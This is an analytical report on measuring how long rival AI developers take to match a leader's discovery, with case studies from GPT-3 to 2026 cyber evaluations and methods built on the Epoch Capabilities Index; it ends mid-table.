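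Some rivals may have come close to a match and given up when somebody else published first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied this problem in structural biology, where teams compete to work out the shapes of proteins. Abandoned projects normally don't appear in publication records. But journals require biologists to upload each structure to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, so Hill and Stein could also see finished projects that never led to a paper. About 15% of the projects that lost a race went unpublished. AI has no such database, and nobody knows how many matches are missing from its public record.

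"No known match" should therefore be a separate entry from "tried and failed". Only the second says much about how difficult the discovery was.

### How independent the match was

The record of each match should include what help the rival had. The time a rival takes to work everything out alone shows how long a secret might last, while the time it takes to copy shows how quickly a published discovery spreads, so an average across both kinds of case measures neither.

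| What the rival had | When to record it | Include in an independent lag? |
|---|---|---|
| No news | The rival had the discovery working before it heard anything of the leader's | Yes |
| News only | The rival knew that someone had succeeded, but not how | No, but worth a separate average |
| Published hints | The leader's papers, code or public remarks revealed part of the method | No |
| The leader's model outputs | The rival trained on text that the leader's model had produced | No |
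| The leader's former staff | People who had worked for the leader joined the rival's project | No |

A lag described as independent should include only matches by rivals who had not heard of the discovery. Rivals who knew only that the discovery had been made still worked out the method themselves, but the news may have made them start much sooner (the four-minute-mile effect).

A laboratory that plans to keep a discovery completely secret needs to know how long rivals take to match a discovery they haven't heard about. If it plans to sell the model but hide the method, it should look at how long rivals take when they have heard about the discovery or can see the model's outputs.

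#### Proving that a rival had no news

Hill and Stein's study is a good model for dating a publication and the first match by a rival. The Protein Data Bank records when a team deposits a structure, but usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race only if each team had made its deposit before the other's structure became public, so neither could have copied from the other's release. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

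A competitor's publication can change the work of teams that had already started. Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their data, but not yet deposited a structure, when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams that had already deposited when a competitor published. The slower teams often added further structures or built on the competitor's findings. Part of the 1.4 years may reflect that slow projects are more likely to be overtaken. Still, the news clearly changed what the teams did, so their finishing dates can't be used to measure independent discovery, even though they started before it.

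AI companies could create similar evidence by depositing dated descriptions of their discoveries with an outside auditor. Without such records, claims of independent discovery usually depend on internal documents or the word of the people involved.

The cases that pass the test are also biased toward short lags. A match without news has to happen before the leader publishes, so its internal lag cannot be longer than the leader's concealment delay, which is 42 days for Claude Mythos Preview. The average lag of the successful cases alone will therefore be too short. If nobody matched Mythos Preview in that time, the useful entry is "not independently matched within 42 days".

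#### When several kinds of help overlap

A match can fall into more than one category. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and worked on Gopher, has said that DeepMind had begun to build larger language models before OpenAI published GPT-3, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. OpenAI had published a paper in January 2020 showing that language models improve predictably with size. The entry for Gopher should therefore include news, published hints and former staff, though there is no evidence that Irving brought any confidential method with him.

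Evidence that a rival trained on another lab's model outputs is often disputed. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers later told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

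The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need those examples, but they can't show whether it used them. More accusations followed in February 2026. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations make distillation by DeepSeek more believable in general, but they don't establish what went into R1. The right entry for R1 is "news: yes; model outputs: disputed".

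Public documents can sometimes settle whether a rival had help. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found Chinese developers using American models' output to train their own. It is therefore worth searching a rival's patents and job notices before recording that it had no help. If the search finds nothing, the answer is still "unknown".

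### A coding sheet for new cases

The sheet below has one entry for each leader-rival pair. Two people should fill it in separately and compare their answers, especially on the standard of matching and the rival's independence, which require the most judgement.

This report adapts its confidence ratings from Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which uses "confident" when sources report all the inputs to an estimate, "likely" when a few are assumed and "speculative" when several assumptions could be wrong. Epoch AI rates figures such as a model's size and training compute, so a "confident" entry in its table may still have an uncertain date. This report therefore rates each date separately.

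| Field | Allowed values | How to record uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | One sentence naming the method, result or score | Make separate entries if more than one applies |
| Model versions | Exact name, version and reasoning setting for both companies | "Unknown version" if the source doesn't specify |
| Leader's first internal use | Earliest and latest possible day | Leave the earliest day blank if nothing limits it |
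| Leader's public dates | A day each for announcement, limited preview, paper, general access and weights, or "none" | Earliest and latest day; never a placeholder such as the 15th |
| Date that starts the clock | One of the leader's dates above, with the question it answers | Give the lag from the next most plausible date as well |
| Standard of matching | Method, result or score | Give a date for each standard that the rival met |
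| Test and margin | Name of the test, score to reach and permitted shortfall | Give the lag with and without the permitted shortfall |
| Possible tuning | Yes, no or unknown, for each company | Add a score from a private or newer test if there is one |
| Outcome | Full match, partial match, tried and failed, abandoned, or no known attempt | For anything but a full match, the last day on which someone checked |
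| Rival's first internal match | Earliest and latest possible day | Same as for the leader |
| Rival's public dates | Same events as for the leader | Same as for the leader |
| Other rivals checked | List of companies | "First known match" if the search was incomplete |
| Help the rival had | Yes, no, disputed or unknown for each of news, published hints, model outputs and former staff | "No" only with positive evidence; otherwise "unknown" |
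| Independent match | Yes only if the answer is "no" for all four kinds of help | "Unknown" if any answer is disputed or unknown and none is "yes" |
| Confidence in each date | Confident, likely or speculative | "Unverified" until a second person has checked it |
| Sources and reasoning | Document, type of date stamp and any calculation | Include evidence that points the other way |

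## Lags measured for single discoveries

Few AI discoveries have good dates for both the leader and a rival. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published on 28 May 2020, has the fullest record, because Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities traced the models that followed it.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. It could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. OpenAI had changed little in the design. It had mainly discovered how much ability a developer could gain by scaling up, so rivals needed money and engineers more than a new idea.

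#### How Cottier chose and dated the models

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense (it uses all its parameters for every token), learned by predicting the next token, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He found 13 such models up to September 2022, including GPT-3 itself. He then studied nine models closely, including two that did not meet the definition but interested him for other reasons.

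The threshold measures what developers put into a model, so a model can pass it without matching GPT-3. Google's LaMDA-PT is on the list, although Cottier thought it was probably worse than GPT-3. Parameter counts are even less reliable. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from 2021, had 207 billion parameters, but its developers trained it with only about a sixth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker.

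Cottier dated each model by the end of its training where he could. He took some of those dates from the developers' papers and estimated others, with 90% confidence intervals one to eight months wide. He warns in his database that it is incomplete and that its sources are not necessarily the most reliable.

The least certain date is when GPT-3 itself finished training. An OpenAI employee told another researcher that the company had delayed the paper for months, and Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that training ended in October 2019, seven months before publication. Every internal lag for GPT-3 depends on that guess.

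#### Gopher

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 and published it in December 2021. Gopher beat the best earlier results on about 81% of the tasks DeepMind compared, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was the first model to outperform GPT-3.

The seven-month and nineteen-month lags for Gopher both start at GPT-3's publication. If OpenAI finished GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it, and DeepMind finished Gopher twelve months before publishing it, the internal-to-internal lag is 19 + 7 − 12 = 14 months. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was probably about five months shorter than the public record suggests. The public could not see a rival's better model until 26 months after OpenAI had finished GPT-3.

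Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months earlier and DeepMind nine months earlier if each had started preparing its paper at once. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they worried about giving wide access to a powerful model. Without those delays, the public lag would have been 14 months (19 + 4 − 9) instead of 19, assuming earlier news of GPT-3 would not have changed DeepMind's schedule.

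The public heard about other rivals before Gopher, so nineteen months overstates the public lag to the first match. The South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021, twelve months after GPT-3. Cottier found little about it beyond a press release and gave it a 50% chance of being at least as capable as GPT-3. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo that August, and in October Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which appears to be better than GPT-3. The public lag is between twelve and seventeen months, depending on which of these models counts as the first match.

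One reader of the study guessed that Anthropic had privately matched GPT-3 by mid-2021. If so, Anthropic's match would still be later than Gopher's, and it would be little evidence of how long outsiders need, because Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3.

#### OPT-175B

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. By Cottier's standard, it was the first explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that succeeded. Its average accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on the 14 benchmarks both developers reported, which only just met his threshold. Researchers could apply to download the weights.

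Meta spent only 78 days of the 23 months getting from the start of the project to a trained model, including 33 days of training, and then took about four months to publish. Counting back from May 2022, the project began around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI's paper. A company with the same chips and software that started on the day of the paper could have had a trained model before the end of summer 2020.

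Meta didn't have the same chips and software in 2020, however. These are Cottier's estimates of what each project required:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (90% interval $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
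| Start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Meta also had Megatron-LM, free software from NVIDIA for training a model across thousands of chips. Anyone who waited until 2022 could do the job for about a seventh of the price, so part of the lag may have been a sensible decision to wait.

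#### What held rivals back

Cottier concludes that the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering experience. He estimates that computing accounted for 87% of what a typical project spent on computing and salaries combined. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 on donated hardware but had to stop at a model with 20 billion parameters, which performed significantly worse than GPT-3. Its lead engineer estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only the computing.

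Cottier's best guess is that publishing OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers two months and Meta two weeks. By that estimate, secrecy about the code explains very little of a 23-month lag for a well-staffed company.

DeepMind and Google could easily afford such a model, and Cottier thinks they were delayed because they were slow to see how useful it would be. DeepMind was already scaling up its language models and needed seven months. Google paid less attention and took an estimated eighteen months to produce PaLM, a much better model published in April 2022. A former Google engineer told Cottier that the company clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but might not have made such a model a priority.

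The attention a discovery gets also affects when rivals learn of it. OpenAI deliberately wrote a dull paper about GPT-3 and published no blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak until 11 July 2020, then rose sharply as early users posted examples of the model writing working software. If a rival's managers learned about GPT-3 from those examples, its lag was six weeks shorter than the publication date implies.

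#### How long an independent match would have taken

Cottier estimates that news of GPT-3 brought work at DeepMind and Google forward by six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. His evidence includes remarks from three researchers and past growth in the computing used for training, which suggested that a model of GPT-3's size would arrive about eleven months later than it did.

He also uses the same six months to estimate how long another developer would have taken to discover a similar model if OpenAI had published nothing. That looks like a mistake if the count starts in May 2020, since DeepMind needed seven months even after OpenAI published. Adding the six months to Gopher's actual date is more plausible and puts an independent match about thirteen months after May 2020, or twenty months after OpenAI finished training. The interval around the six-month estimate is so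 wide that the thirteen months could be anywhere from eight to twenty-five.

#### Was OPT-175B really a match?

Several readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3, regardless of benchmark results. One suspected that critics were comparing it with the improved GPT-3 of 2022. Cottier found that Meta had mostly used OpenAI's original 2020 results, so a changed comparison was unlikely to explain the complaints.

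He accepted the objection. In January 2023 he added a note saying that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable overall, and that he probably wouldn't have called it a successful replication if he had started the study then. Without OPT-175B, the study contains no successful explicit replication, and the 23-month figure is only the time to a serious attempt. The seven-month figure for Gopher is unaffected.

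Another reader doubted that GPT-3 was typical. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from descriptions, in April 2022, and by August anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a comparable model. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion had needed about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3, on chips up to six times as efficient, which would make it roughly 36 times cheaper to train. The comparison supports his view that cost matters, but it also means that the GPT-3 lags don't give a general rate.

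### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 came from a discovery about training, so rivals with a good language model could try the method without first building a much larger model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project named Q*, which could solve some school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 on its successor, Strawberry, which was meant to improve reasoning. If Q* was an early form of the method behind o1, OpenAI had that early form working at least ten months before it released o1-preview. However, the link between Q* and o1 depends on anonymous sources, and an early method that solves school problems is much less capable than o1.

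Rivals followed within weeks of one another:

- DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, after 69 days. By its own account, the model performed about as well as o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks.
- Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ in late November.
- Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December, after 98 days.
- DeepSeek released the full R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025, after 130 days. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 the same day.
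- Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first public reasoning model, on 24 February, after 165 days.

The best measure of the rivals' lag is the 69 days they took to match o1-preview on those benchmarks. R1 is better compared with the full version of o1, a considerably stronger model than o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. R1 came out 46 days later and roughly equalled it. Measuring R1's lag from September would include almost three months when the full o1 wasn't yet public.

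Release dates do not show when rivals began work. DeepSeek described GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. It therefore had an important part of the method before it could have learned anything from o1's release. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic, like DeepSeek and OpenAI, had found that this kind of training greatly improved performance. He argued that several companies could produce good reasoning models at about the same time because the approach was new and the early gains were cheap. Neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic gave a starting date in these accounts.

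Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If true, Anthropic had the method about 151 days before customers could use it, and the public lag of 165 days is almost entirely Anthropic's concealment delay. The rumour is plausible because a small experiment can confirm that a method works, though matching o1's scores would have taken longer.

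Even if a rival matched the method in two weeks, OpenAI's lead could have been longer. If OpenAI had the method by November 2023, the lag counted from its internal discovery would be at least ten months. Both the two-week and ten-month figures rely on hearsay.

Rivals may also have used less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If followers needed only a tenth as much computing power, a shortage of it would delay them much less than it did after GPT-3.

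### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It won CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers collected predictions in the summer of 2020 and announced the results on 30 November, so DeepMind had a working system at least three months before the public heard about it.

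DeepMind outlined the method at the time but did not publish a paper until 15 July 2021. In the meantime, David Baker's academic group at the University of Washington built its own system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the group knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or training details. The group posted a preprint in mid-June 2021, six and a half months after the contest results, and its journal paper appeared on the same day as DeepMind's.

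RoseTTAFold did not fully match AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read the scores off a published chart and got an average of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 on a measure of how closely a predicted shape fits the real one. RoseTTAFold would therefore fail Cottier's 2% threshold. But Baker's group had reproduced much of the method and a good part of the improvement, with four weeks of training on 64 chips.

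Nobody knows how long rivals would have taken to fully match AlphaFold 2 without further help, because DeepMind released the system's code and trained parameters with its paper. Researchers could use the original from then on. In 2022, an academic-led project called OpenFold trained a system of similar accuracy from scratch, but it worked from DeepMind's paper and code.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind disclosed it in a different order, publishing early results on 31 October 2023 and a paper explaining the method on 8 May 2024, but withholding the code until November 2024. Until then, outsiders could use the system only through a website with tight limits.

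Several groups had built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 before its code came out. Baidu described one, HelixFold3, at the end of August 2024. On 9 September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, ten months after the first AlphaFold 3 results and four months after the paper. By the company's figures, Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of a standard set of protein–drug problems, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. A team at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November.

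The four-month figure measures how quickly a capable team can rebuild a system from a detailed description. The paper may have saved much more than the two or three months between this figure and RoseTTAFold's six and a half months, because RoseTTAFold fell ten points short and Chai-1 did not.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, sat their papers on 15 and 16 July 2025. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score, 35 out of 42, two days later, on 21 July. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's.

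The public lag is two days, but it reflects when the companies chose to announce more than a difference in ability. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company had not announced its result on Friday 18 July because the Olympiad's board had asked companies to wait. If DeepMind had its result by then, it matched OpenAI independently of OpenAI's announcement, and the lag from OpenAI's publication to DeepMind's internal match is negative.

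A contest with new problems is a good way to compare rivals, since both companies faced the same questions in the same week and neither could have trained on them. But it can't show which company reached gold-medal standard first. Either might have had a good enough model in May and no new Olympiad to test it on. DeepMind had come within a point of gold in July 2024 with a system that wrote proofs in a formal computer language, so both companies had a year to reach the standard. Either could have reached it internally several months before the other.

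### Mythos Preview's cyber abilities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

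AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the same test, also in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI places both models' jumps in ability in April 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the public lag was at most 23 days. Anthropic's staff got access to an early version on 24 February, so the internal lag was at most 65 days. The internal lag could be much shorter, or even negative, because the date OpenAI first had GPT-5.5 working is unknown.

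OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in that time, because a training run alone might take months and few outsiders had access to the model. The two companies were probably working towards similar abilities in parallel. But OpenAI may have heard rumours before April, so the match doesn't quite meet the standard for independence.

Equal scores on ten attempts are also weak evidence that the two models are equally good. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's shorter tasks don't separate the models well either, because both score close to the top of the scale. On the six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within a fixed limit on the text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and succeeded on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

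Anthropic had meanwhile improved its model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI published results for a newer version on 13 May. That version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, but if the April and newer versions were equally good, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which was a clearer advance because no model had completed it before. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched the April version of Mythos Preview on one test, while Anthropic already had a version that could also complete a second.

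The match also covers only one kind of attack. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A rival could match Mythos Preview on these networks and still be much worse at attacking a properly defended company.

Developers of open-weight models took longer. AISI found that the best one at the time of testing, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. No open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview, so the lag was at least 55 days.

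### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases the rival already had much of what it needed when the leader published. DeepMind was scaling up language models before GPT-3, DeepSeek had its training algorithm before o1, and OpenAI must have been well advanced with GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag depended largely on whether the rival was already trying. Meta is the clearest example, since its lag was 23 months but the work took 78 days.

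Rivals also had their matching models working months before they made them public. The delay was twelve months for Gopher, four for OPT-175B and, if the rumour is right, five for Anthropic's reasoning models. OpenAI seems to have kept both GPT-3 and its reasoning method private for months too, so the delays on the two sides partly cancel out when the lag is measured between public announcements.

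The public lags shrink from a year or more after GPT-3 to a few weeks in 2026, but six discoveries are far too few to establish a trend. Differences between the cases would also produce the same pattern. GPT-3 required an unusually large investment in something most companies had not yet decided they wanted, whereas in the Olympiad and Mythos Preview cases, rich laboratories were already pursuing the same goals.

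The selection is biased as well. OpenAI made three of the six discoveries, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. All six were famous, which attracts imitators, and in every case the leader announced its success. The selection could not include methods that a laboratory never disclosed, and it was unlikely to include any that nobody has matched. Both omissions probably make the typical lag look shorter than it is.

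The table gives each lag as far as the dates allow. Where a label combines "internal" and "public", the first word describes the leader's date and the second describes the rival's. The internal dates for GPT-3 depend on Cottier's October 2019 guess, and those for o1 depend on the assumption that Q* was the same method.

| Discovery and rival's match | Public to public | Public to internal | Internal to internal | Internal to public | How close the match was |
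|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → HyperCLOVA | 12 months | at most 12 months | at most 19 months | 19 months | Uncertain |
| GPT-3 → Gopher | 19 months | 7 months | 14 months | 26 months | Better overall |
| GPT-3 → OPT-175B | 23 months | 19 months | 26 months | 30 months | Close on benchmarks, probably worse in use |
| o1-preview → R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days | at most 69 days | unknown | at least 12 months | Similar on two mathematics tests |
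| o1-preview → Anthropic's reasoning models | 165 days | 2 weeks (rumour) | at least 10 months | at least 15 months | Same method; early scores unknown |
| Full o1 → R1 | 46 days | at most 46 days | unknown | more than 46 days | Ahead on 5 of 11 benchmarks |
| AlphaFold 2 → RoseTTAFold | 6½ months | at most 6½ months | unknown | at least 9½ months | Partial, about 10 points lower |
| AlphaFold 3 → Chai-1 | 10 months from first results, 4 from the paper | at most 10 months | unknown | at least 10 months | Equal on one standard test |
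| Olympiad gold, OpenAI → Google DeepMind | 2 days | below zero | unknown, either sign | at least 2 days | Same score |
| Mythos Preview → GPT-5.5 | at most 23 days | at most 23 days | at most 65 days | 42 to 65 days | Same success rate on one simulated attack |

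## Calculating how far one group of models is behind another

Comparing whole groups of models, such as open-weight and closed ones, avoids the bias of studying only famous discoveries, because the comparison can include every model with a score. This method measures only capability lags, not idea lags.

### Looking back from the follower's score

The simplest calculation takes the follower's score and finds the first day on which one of the leader's models had it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. If a developer releases an open-weight model with score S on day D, then

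gap at release = D − T

where T is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored S or more.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had become the first closed model to reach that score on 1 September, so T was 1 September and the gap was 64 days. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and T was still 1 September, so the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

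The gap grows by one day each day until the trailing group releases a better model, and then it drops. Gaps measured on release days are therefore the low points. Between 4 November and 3 December the average gap was about 78 days, which describes the month better than the gap on either date.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its square root would not change the time gaps. The index does need to rank old and new models correctly. Raschka used the company's Progress Index because the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version.

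Subtracting one gap from another is riskier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models on 3 December. Raschka subtracts Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day gap from Ergo's and puts the Chinese and American open-weight leaders about three months apart. But that difference is how long the closed models took to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, 27 days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so Ergo reached 323 only 27 days after the Chinese models did, unless an earlier Chinese open-weight model had already scored that high.

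### Choosing the model that starts the clock

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Raschka calculated that it was 71 days behind, yet developers of open-weight models also needed 16 months to match GPT-4. The scores and release dates below, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, show how both figures can be right. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and in Epoch AI's data it was the first open-weight model to score higher than any of these four closed models.

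| Closed model | Release | ECI | Days until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 497 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 145 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 71 |

The best closed score had risen by less than three points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so Meta's Llama overtook all four models at once. Measuring back from Llama's score counts only the time since the most recent of the four, which gives the shortest lag in the table.

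The time rivals took to match a model runs from that model's release to the release of the first rival that reached its score. For GPT-4, this was 16 months if only open-weight rivals count. It was 352 days if any other company counts, because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher than GPT-4. The 71-day figure is the same measurement for GPT-4o. It is also how far behind Llama was on the day it came out, but it greatly understates how long OpenAI was the only company with a model at GPT-4's level.

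A tiny difference in score can also change the calculated gap. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.17 points more than GPT-4o on the ECI, so the first closed model to score at least as high as Llama was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024. This makes the gap at release 33 days, instead of the 71 days it would be if GPT-4o counted as a match. Nobody can measure a model's ability to within 0.17 points, so a good method needs a way to handle near-ties.

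### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can cover several years of progress. In scores that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so GSM8K is too easy to separate recent models. GPT-4 solved only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, while GPT-5 solved 91%. GPT-5 solved 27% of FrontierMath, a still harder set that is too difficult to separate old models.

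The ECI joins such tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, α_b, controls how quickly scores rise around that point. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

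The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all of them are about equally hard, models go from failing almost everything to solving almost everything within a narrow range of capability, so the slope is steep. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive within that range and useless outside it, while a test with questions of mixed difficulty covers a wider range less precisely.

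Take two invented tests. The easy one has difficulty 130 and slope 0.2, and the hard one has difficulty 150 and slope 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |

Now suppose one model took only the easy test and scored 88%, while another took only the hard test and scored 50%. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α for a score of p. This puts the second model at 150, above the first at 140, even though its raw score is lower.

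The same formula shows why nearly perfect scores are bad for measuring lags. On the easy test, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5 points. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the first difference equals about five days of progress and the second about three months. One or two lucky answers on a test that is too easy could therefore change the estimated lag by three months.

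#### Estimating the numbers

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together from 1,324 scores. These scores cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program adjusts the estimates to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. The method needs many models with scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the team left out any model with three scores or fewer.

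The scale can't be determined from the scores alone. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. An ECI of 140 means nothing by itself, but a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

#### Where the index can mislead

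Ho and colleagues point out that the ECI differs from item response theory, the method behind many school and university tests, although people often call it that. Item response theory uses the result on every question, whereas the ECI uses each benchmark's overall score, because developers often publish nothing more detailed. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would double its weight.

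A single number also can't fully describe a model. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Claude Opus 4 and a version of Grok-3 mini both had an ECI of about 140, but the Claude model solved 60% of the OTIS Mock AIME problems and the Grok model solved 78%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than it predicted on one that uses images. A follower can therefore match the leader's ECI and still be months behind on the ability somebody cares about.

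Old scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results. In the May 2026 data, Grok 4 was 0.16 points ahead of the released o3, so it counted as matching o3 after 84 days. By September, Grok 4 was 0.15 points behind, so the first rival with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag became 216 days. The scores of Grok 4 and o3 had hardly changed, and the two models were effectively equal in both versions of the data.

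### Epoch AI's daily average

Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 deals with both the saw teeth and the near-ties. It covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and for each day Epoch AI took these steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day.
2. Compare it with the models that had held the record up to then.
3. Find the most recent day on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
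4. Count the days since.

The result is the average of the 148 daily gaps.

Epoch AI uses a statistical method called the bootstrap to decide whether one model is "significantly better" than another. It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the ECI from that set. It repeats this many times. The open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the repeats.

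Epoch AI compares the two models within each repeat because they share some of their errors. For example, if a random set makes one benchmark look unusually hard, every model that did well on it gets a higher rating. Checking whether the two published error ranges overlap would ignore these shared errors and make many clear differences look doubtful.

#### One day worked through

On 1 May 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6 in that month's data. The dates and scores in this table are real, but the percentages are invented to show how the rule works.

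| Closed model | Release | ECI | Repeats in which Kimi K2.6 is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 70% |
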